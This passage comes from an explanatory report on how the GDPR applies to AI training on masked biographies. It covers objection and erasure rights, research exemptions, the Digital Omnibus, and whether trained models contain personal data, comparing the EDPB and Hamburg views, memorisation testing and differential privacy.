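If the exception applies, the owner must still publish the information that individual letters would have contained, including the categories of data, the purpose, the legal ground and the sources. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of the web pages and the dates they were collected, which would let Marr find out that her biography is in the collection.

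This openness can weaken the masking, because anyone who obtained the masked texts could use a precise list of sources to find the originals. As long as the texts stay in-house, the danger arises mainly if they leak. If the owner also plans to share the masked corpus, a more precise notice makes the people in it easier to identify.

### Objection and erasure without names

If the owner relies on legitimate interests to process Marr's data, Article 21 lets her object for reasons relating to her particular situation. The owner must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Article 17 lets her have her data erased in some cases, such as after a successful objection. Both rights are difficult to use if the owner cannot tell which text is about her.

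Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller whose purpose does not require identifying people need not keep or obtain identifying information merely to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it is unable to identify someone, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, such as access, correction and erasure, do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. European Law Blog's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* points out that Article 11 does not remove the right to object, which is in Article 21.

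An owner who keeps the originals cannot use Article 11, because the owner can search them for "Marr", find her biography and any others that mention her, and remove the masked copies. This works smoothly only if each masked copy has a reference to its original, which the owner must keep away from the training team.

If the owner has deleted the originals, Marr has to help find her text. She could tell the owner that she conducted a chamber orchestra and now teaches in the same town. If several texts fit, she may have to disclose her epilepsy to show which is hers. She would then be giving the owner a named health record to have an unnamed one deleted. If her biography was published, asking her for a sentence from it would be less intrusive.

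The owner should settle objections before training begins, because developers cannot yet easily remove personal data from a finished model. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) lists this among the limitations that the EDPB acknowledges. The owner also has to compare any opt-out list with the biographies before masking them, because the list consists of names. After masking, the owner can match the list to the texts only if it has kept the originals.

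### Research, journalism and literature

Some of these conditions are lighter for scientific research. The EDPB adopted its draft Guidelines 1/2026 on research in April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, further processing for research counts as compatible with the original purpose of collection. The controller does not need to run the compatibility test but must still check that its original legal ground suits the research. It may also ask for "broad consent" when it does not yet know the exact research purposes.

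The draft lists six factors for deciding what counts as scientific research, and the member states drew on them for their own definition in the Digital Omnibus. According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), research must be independent, contribute to the public interest, develop scientific knowledge, follow a systematic and ethical method, and produce results that others can verify. A university linguist who trains a model on masked biographies to study how they portray women conductors, and publishes the methods and findings, should qualify. A company that trains a commercial writing tool and keeps its methods secret would struggle to qualify, even if it calls the team a research department.

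The research exception for sensitive data in Article 9(2)(j) applies only where EU or national law provides for it, so the linguist has to check the law of the country concerned. Article 89 also requires safeguards, which may include pseudonymisation.

Biographers often benefit from a different rule, Article 85, which requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. States must provide exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression where these are necessary. Without such exemptions, a biographer might need Marr's consent to mention her illness. Each state writes its own exemptions, so the details vary.

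The exemption depends on the purpose of the processing, so it does not automatically cover later uses of the same text. The biographer used Marr's data to tell readers about her, while the owner uses them to teach a model sentence patterns. It is hard to see why freedom of expression would require exemptions from Marr's rights for training, which does not inform the public about her, although a developer could argue that a writing tool serves literary expression. The argument is stronger for a newspaper that trains a model on its own archive to help journalists search it, but the newspaper would still need support in national law. For the biography collection, it is safer to assume that the exemption covered the writing and publication, and that training needs its own justification.

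### The Omnibus provisions on AI

The Digital Omnibus, as the European Commission proposed it, would have changed two of these conditions and the disputed definition of personal data. A new Article 88c would have confirmed that developers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and would have given people an unconditional right to object. A new exception to Article 9 would have covered sensitive data in the development and operation of AI.

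The Council's presidency dropped Article 88c in April 2026. It noted that data-protection authorities had already accepted legitimate interests as a ground for AI, so the article would add no certainty. Some member states also objected to putting a technology-specific rule in a law meant to be technology-neutral, and to singling out one legal ground when the GDPR ranks none above the others. Others doubted that developers could implement an unconditional right to object.

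Dropping Article 88c therefore protected people in some ways but left them with a weaker right to object. Marr could have refused under that article without explanation, but under Article 21 she has to give reasons relating to her own situation, and the owner may argue that its grounds outweigh them.

The member states kept this approach in the position they agreed in October 2026. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, companies could train on personal data, even without pseudonymising them, if they have a legitimate interest. Article 6 would remain the legal ground, and the existing right to object would remain too. The Commission would also have to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized businesses.

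The presidency's April text kept the exception for sensitive data but limited it to incidental and residual processing, where the developer did not intend to process such data. It also added safeguards that several member states had requested. The Council of the EU describes this as consistent with the February joint opinion of the EDPB and the EDPS.

With a statutory exception, developers would not have to argue that they resemble a search engine, as they would if they relied on *GC and Others*. Under the April wording, the exception could cover the 150 biographies in which the owner's filter missed an illness. It would not cover an owner who knowingly leaves "epilepsy" in Marr's biography because the redactor looks only for names, places and dates.

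## Whether the trained model contains personal data

Suppose the owner trains a model on the masked biographies and wants to sell it. The buyer would receive a large file of numbers, not the biographies. If those numbers contain personal data, anyone who stores, sells or runs the model is processing that data, and Ilse Marr has rights against each of these parties. If they don't, the GDPR no longer applies to the model once training ends.

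The trained model may contain personal data even if the owner's masked corpus is anonymous. According to the *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) by Germany's federal data-protection commissioner (BfDI), developers train on so much data that they generally cannot anonymise a model completely and reliably. The owner's 100,000 biographies, if they are as long as Marr's, contain only 3.6 million words. Meta trained one version of its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Bortnikov and Gosten's *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (2026), a presentation for the same authority. The owner would therefore fine-tune (train further) a base model that somebody else had trained on the web, and that earlier training data almost certainly included text about real people by name.

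### The EDPB's test for models

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted on 17 December 2024, answers questions from the Irish data-protection authority about models trained on personal data. The EDPB concluded that such models are not always anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in their parameters in a mathematical form that somebody can turn back into text. A model built to provide personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

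Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are both insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

- that somebody extracts personal data directly from the model, for instance by analysing its parameters;
- that somebody obtains personal data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

The standard is again the means reasonably likely to be used to identify a person, including by people who were never supposed to have the model. An internal model may need less testing than one anybody can download.

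Authorities look at how the developer chose its sources, whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised text, how it trained the model and which attacks it tested. Masking the biographies therefore counts in the owner's favour. But withstanding known attacks does not show that the model would withstand others. If the owner's records do not convince the authority that the measures worked, it may find that the owner has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

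The 2026 draft guidelines connect this test to the inference criterion. The EDPB treats prompting a model as a way of drawing inferences from it, so a model fails if someone can use prompts to obtain new and meaningful information about a particular person.

### The Hamburg authority's objection

Five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data.

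The argument starts from how a model breaks text into tokens. The name Mia Müller becomes fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model stores only the tendency of "ller" to follow "Mü" in certain contexts, not the name itself. The identifiers that the Court of Justice had treated as personal data, such as internet addresses and vehicle numbers, each point to a particular person or object. Neither a word fragment nor the strength of its connection to another fragment does this. The authority concluded that the contents of a model do not relate to anybody, so the means anyone has of identifying a person are irrelevant.

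Researchers had already extracted training text from models, but the Hamburg authority doubted that this changed the legal result. It argued that matching text could be a coincidence, and that an attacker could check this only against the original training data, which developers rarely publish. One research team had put the cost of its attack at $200. The authority replied that this covered only the 25 million queries, not the researchers' time and expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. It considered such effort disproportionate and thought that breaking through a developer's safeguards might be illegal in Germany.

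The argument about tokens is weak, because the individual letters of a printed biography do not relate to anybody either. The question is whether someone can extract the statement about Marr from the model. The EDPB similarly states that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. A model that reproduced only Marr's biography would still contain her data, even though, as the Hamburg authority observed, no key can restore the whole training set from a model the way a key restores an encrypted file.

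The argument about effort was stronger in 2024 than it is now. In Wen and Li's tests, some models named people using only what they had learned in training, and the attacks required no special access. Someone who asks a model about a conductor can also check the answer in an old newspaper, without seeing the training data.

The two authorities agree that the GDPR covers the training itself and any personal data in a system's output. They differ on the model:

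| Situation | Hamburg authority | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| A company stores the model on its server | Not processing of personal data | Processing, unless the model is anonymous |
| Marr asks for her data to be erased | Applies to inputs and outputs | Can also apply to the model |
| The developer trained the model unlawfully | No effect on a company that uses it | The company should have checked how the developer obtained the data |

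### Positions and rulings since the opinion

The French data-protection authority followed the EDPB in July 2025, publishing recommendations based on the view that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because they memorise training data (CNIL, 2025).

German opinion remains divided. The BfDI received 30 usable submissions to its 2025 consultation, more than half of them from business. Two thirds favoured assessing models case by case, one sixth thought language models were always anonymous, and one sixth thought they never were. Bortnikov and Gosten note that the "always anonymous" position contradicts the EDPB's opinion. Asked about the risk of somebody extracting personal data, 37% called it real or high and 27% called it low. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, so they don't show how often extraction succeeds. In *DSGVO-Reform* (December 2025),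 the joint conference of Germany's data-protection authorities (DSK) saw a need for legislation on personal data in the development, training and operation of AI.

A German court has since dealt with a very similar argument in a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that on 11 November 2025 the court ruled that memorising lyrics in a model is an act of reproduction. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it enough that the model could produce the lyrics in recognisable form, and irrelevant that they existed only as probability values spread across many parameters. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court.

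The court applied copyright law, so its ruling does not settle whether a model contains personal data under data-protection law. But the court did reject the argument that text stored only as probabilities is not stored. Famous lyrics also appear on the web many times, which makes them much easier to memorise than a provincial conductor's biography.

### Memorisation and how to test for it

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), a position paper, states that most language models memorise parts of their training text word for word or nearly so. The BfDI defines memorisation more broadly, to include reproducing the sense of a text where this helps to identify somebody. Under that definition, a model that explains in its own words why Marr stopped conducting has memorised her biography.

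The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists signs that a model is likely to memorise training data. They include duplicated texts, many parameters relative to the amount of training text, fine-tuning on personal data, and rare or unusual records, which a model tends to memorise first.

That last sign is especially bad for biographies, since people with unusual lives are also the easiest to identify. Suppose an attacker can extract 1% of the 100,000 masked biographies from the model, and 1% of the masked texts identify their subjects. The attacker can identify about 10 people (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01) if the two groups overlap only by chance, but 1,000 if both groups consist of the same unusual lives.

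The simplest test is to give the model the opening of a training text and see whether it continues with the original words. Masking makes this harder, because thousands of the biographies now begin with the same labels, so an opening no longer identifies a single text. An attacker could still start from a distinctive phrase such as "left her post after treatment for". In a *membership inference* attack, the tester checks whether the model predicts a text noticeably better than similar texts that were not in its training data, which suggests that the text was. Membership alone can reveal something about a person, for example if a collection contains only musicians who gave up their careers through illness.

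A text that does not come out at the first attempt may come out later, because models choose their words partly at random. One method that respondents suggested to the BfDI therefore estimates the chance of reproducing a text within a given number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a prompt produces Marr's biography once in a thousand attempts, someone who runs it a thousand times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

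CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks. In its example, a hospital fine-tunes a language model, already trained on public text, on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that the reports are as exposed as the public text, or it can try more difficult attacks to find out how well the reports are protected. An owner of masked biographies will probably face the same choice.

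In *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, Ted, a privacy consultant who blogs under that name, argues that such tests can only show the minimum a model has memorised, because attacks keep improving. He also objects to average rates because, by his estimate, failing to protect 0.01% of the people in a web-scale dataset would expose half a million of them.

If someone extracts Marr's biography from a model that the owner had declared anonymous, the owner may have to treat this as a data breach. According to CNIL, the owner is not necessarily at fault if it documented a sufficient analysis, could not have foreseen the new attack and reacted properly. CNIL may still require the owner to retrain or withdraw the model.

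### Masking compared with differential privacy

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), by Lukas and colleagues, is the standard early comparison of defences. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on court cases, health-related texts and e-mails, then tried to extract names and other personal details. Masking such details before training largely kept them out of the model's output, but attackers could often still tell whether a given text had been in the training data. Differential privacy, which limits what a model can learn from any one text, made this hard to detect, but about 3% of the personal details still leaked. Combining the two methods protected best but damaged the model's quality most.

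The EDPB's test for inferences, in which the owner repeats an attack with Marr's record left out, works for trained models too. Differential privacy turns this comparison into a mathematical limit:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D is the training data, and D′ is the same data without one record. M is the randomised training procedure, and S is any set of models it might produce, such as all those whose answers about Marr mention epilepsy. The smaller ε is, the less one record can change the result. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

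Suppose a model trained without Marr's record had a one-in-a-million chance of attributing epilepsy to her. Ignoring δ, with ε = 2 her record can raise that chance to at most about 7 in a million. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%. CNIL asks for "acceptable levels" of differential privacy, which leaves the developer to justify its choice of ε.

Differentially private training limits how far each text can shift the parameters and adds random noise at every step. The noise also obscures useful patterns. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters trained this way from the start, with ε of at most 2. When researchers prompted it with 50 tokens from a training text, they detected no memorisation of the next 50. But its general ability was roughly that of models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

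The definition of a record matters as much as ε. VaultGemma's guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a fact that appears in many of them. If Marr appears in her own biography, in a pupil's and in the history of the orchestra, and the guarantee protects one text at a time, the exponent triples. With ε = 2, the factor rises from about 7 to about 400. The owner should therefore group all the texts that mention Marr into one record before training, and it must consult the originals to do this.

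Testing people individually would answer the EDPB's question more directly, but the owner would have to train a separate model for each person, leaving out that person's data. Differential privacy covers all 100,000 people with one training run.

### A base model that has read the newspaper

Masking the biographies does not remove what the base model has already learned. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) regards the prompt as the means of identification. A user who asks a chatbot who heads the Swiss data-protection authority gets a name, although the question contained none. If the base model was trained on an article about the Tarvik Chamber Orchestra, a user who asks who conducted it until 2011 may get Marr's name, even if the owner's redactor masked it.

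To see what the masked biography adds, the owner can fine-tune one model with it and another without it, then ask both why the conductor left. These answers are invented:

| What the base model read | Answer without the masked biography | Answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| An article that names Marr but not her illness | Marr left in 2011 | Marr left after treatment for epilepsy |
| An article that reports her illness | Marr left because of epilepsy | Marr left because of epilepsy |

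In the first row, the model has linked a name from the newspaper to a diagnosis from the masked text. A model might do this because both texts describe the same career, and the link would defeat the masking. The biography then supports a specific and meaningful inference about Marr.

In the second row, the biography has added nothing, but the model still contains Marr's personal data. The training data includes the newspaper article about her, which only the developer of the base model can remove. The owner can therefore show that the biographies added no personal data, but not that the model is anonymous.

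Ted makes the same distinction. He sees no realistic circumstances in which a model trained on the whole web is anonymous, but he thinks differential privacy or proper anonymisation can protect the texts used for fine-tuning. An owner who has carefully applied either method to the biographies may claim that the model does not process personal data from them, but should not call the model itself anonymous.

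According to CNIL, using a system built around a non-anonymous model may also fall outside the GDPR if users cannot access the model itself and attack tests show that the chance of extracting personal data is insignificant. Developers often use output filters to reduce this chance. A filter that looks for names would block the answers in the table but not a memorised copy of the masked biography, because the redactor has already removed the names. To catch such copies, the owner would also have to compare the output with the training texts.

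### What open training corpora mask

Most developers do not publish their training data, but a few document their corpora in detail. *Dolma* (Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of three trillion tokens. Its developers used programs to mask e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in documents that contained up to five of them, and to remove documents that contained more. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo and colleagues, 2024) describes a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens whose developers masked e-mail addresses and public IP addresses. They did not mask phone numbers because their search patterns flagged too many other numbers.

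Marr's original biography would pass through either filter unchanged because it contains no contact details, so her name, career and epilepsy would all reach the model. Masking of this kind protects people against unwanted calls and e-mails but does not make a corpus anonymous. A developer who reports having "removed personal information" in this way has therefore shown very little about whether the resulting model is anonymous.

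There are practical reasons for masking so little. According to Ted, a program would need a definition of personal data that it could apply without context, but the same description might come from a short story or from a harassment campaign against a real person. Removing everything that might be personal would badly damage the model and still miss many cases. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* points out that models with more capacity memorise more personal data, so larger models trained on equally lightly masked text probably retain more.

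### Models trained unlawfully

Suppose that the owner had no legal ground for training on the biographies. The EDPB distinguishes three situations.

If the model retains personal data and the owner keeps using it, an authority can fine the owner, restrict the processing or order the deletion of part of the training data. If that is not enough, the authority can order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. It may consider whether the owner could fix the problem by retraining. If the owner relies on legitimate interests for using the model, the earlier breach is likely to count against it in the balancing test.

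A publisher that buys and uses the model is responsible for its own processing. Before using it, the publisher should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach, and it should check more thoroughly if the use is risky for the people concerned. Under the Hamburg authority's approach, the developer's breach would not affect the publisher's use of the model.

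If the owner anonymises the model before anybody uses it, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, even if the training was unlawful. This could encourage developers to train unlawfully and anonymise the model afterwards. But the authority can still act against the unlawful training and intervene in the anonymisation, and the owner has to prove that the model is anonymous. National law may be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that bans the use of data processed in breach of data-protection rules.

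The third route is hard to take with a fine-tuned model. The owner can delete the biographies and fine-tune the base model again without them, but the new model will still contain whatever the base model learned about Marr from the newspaper.
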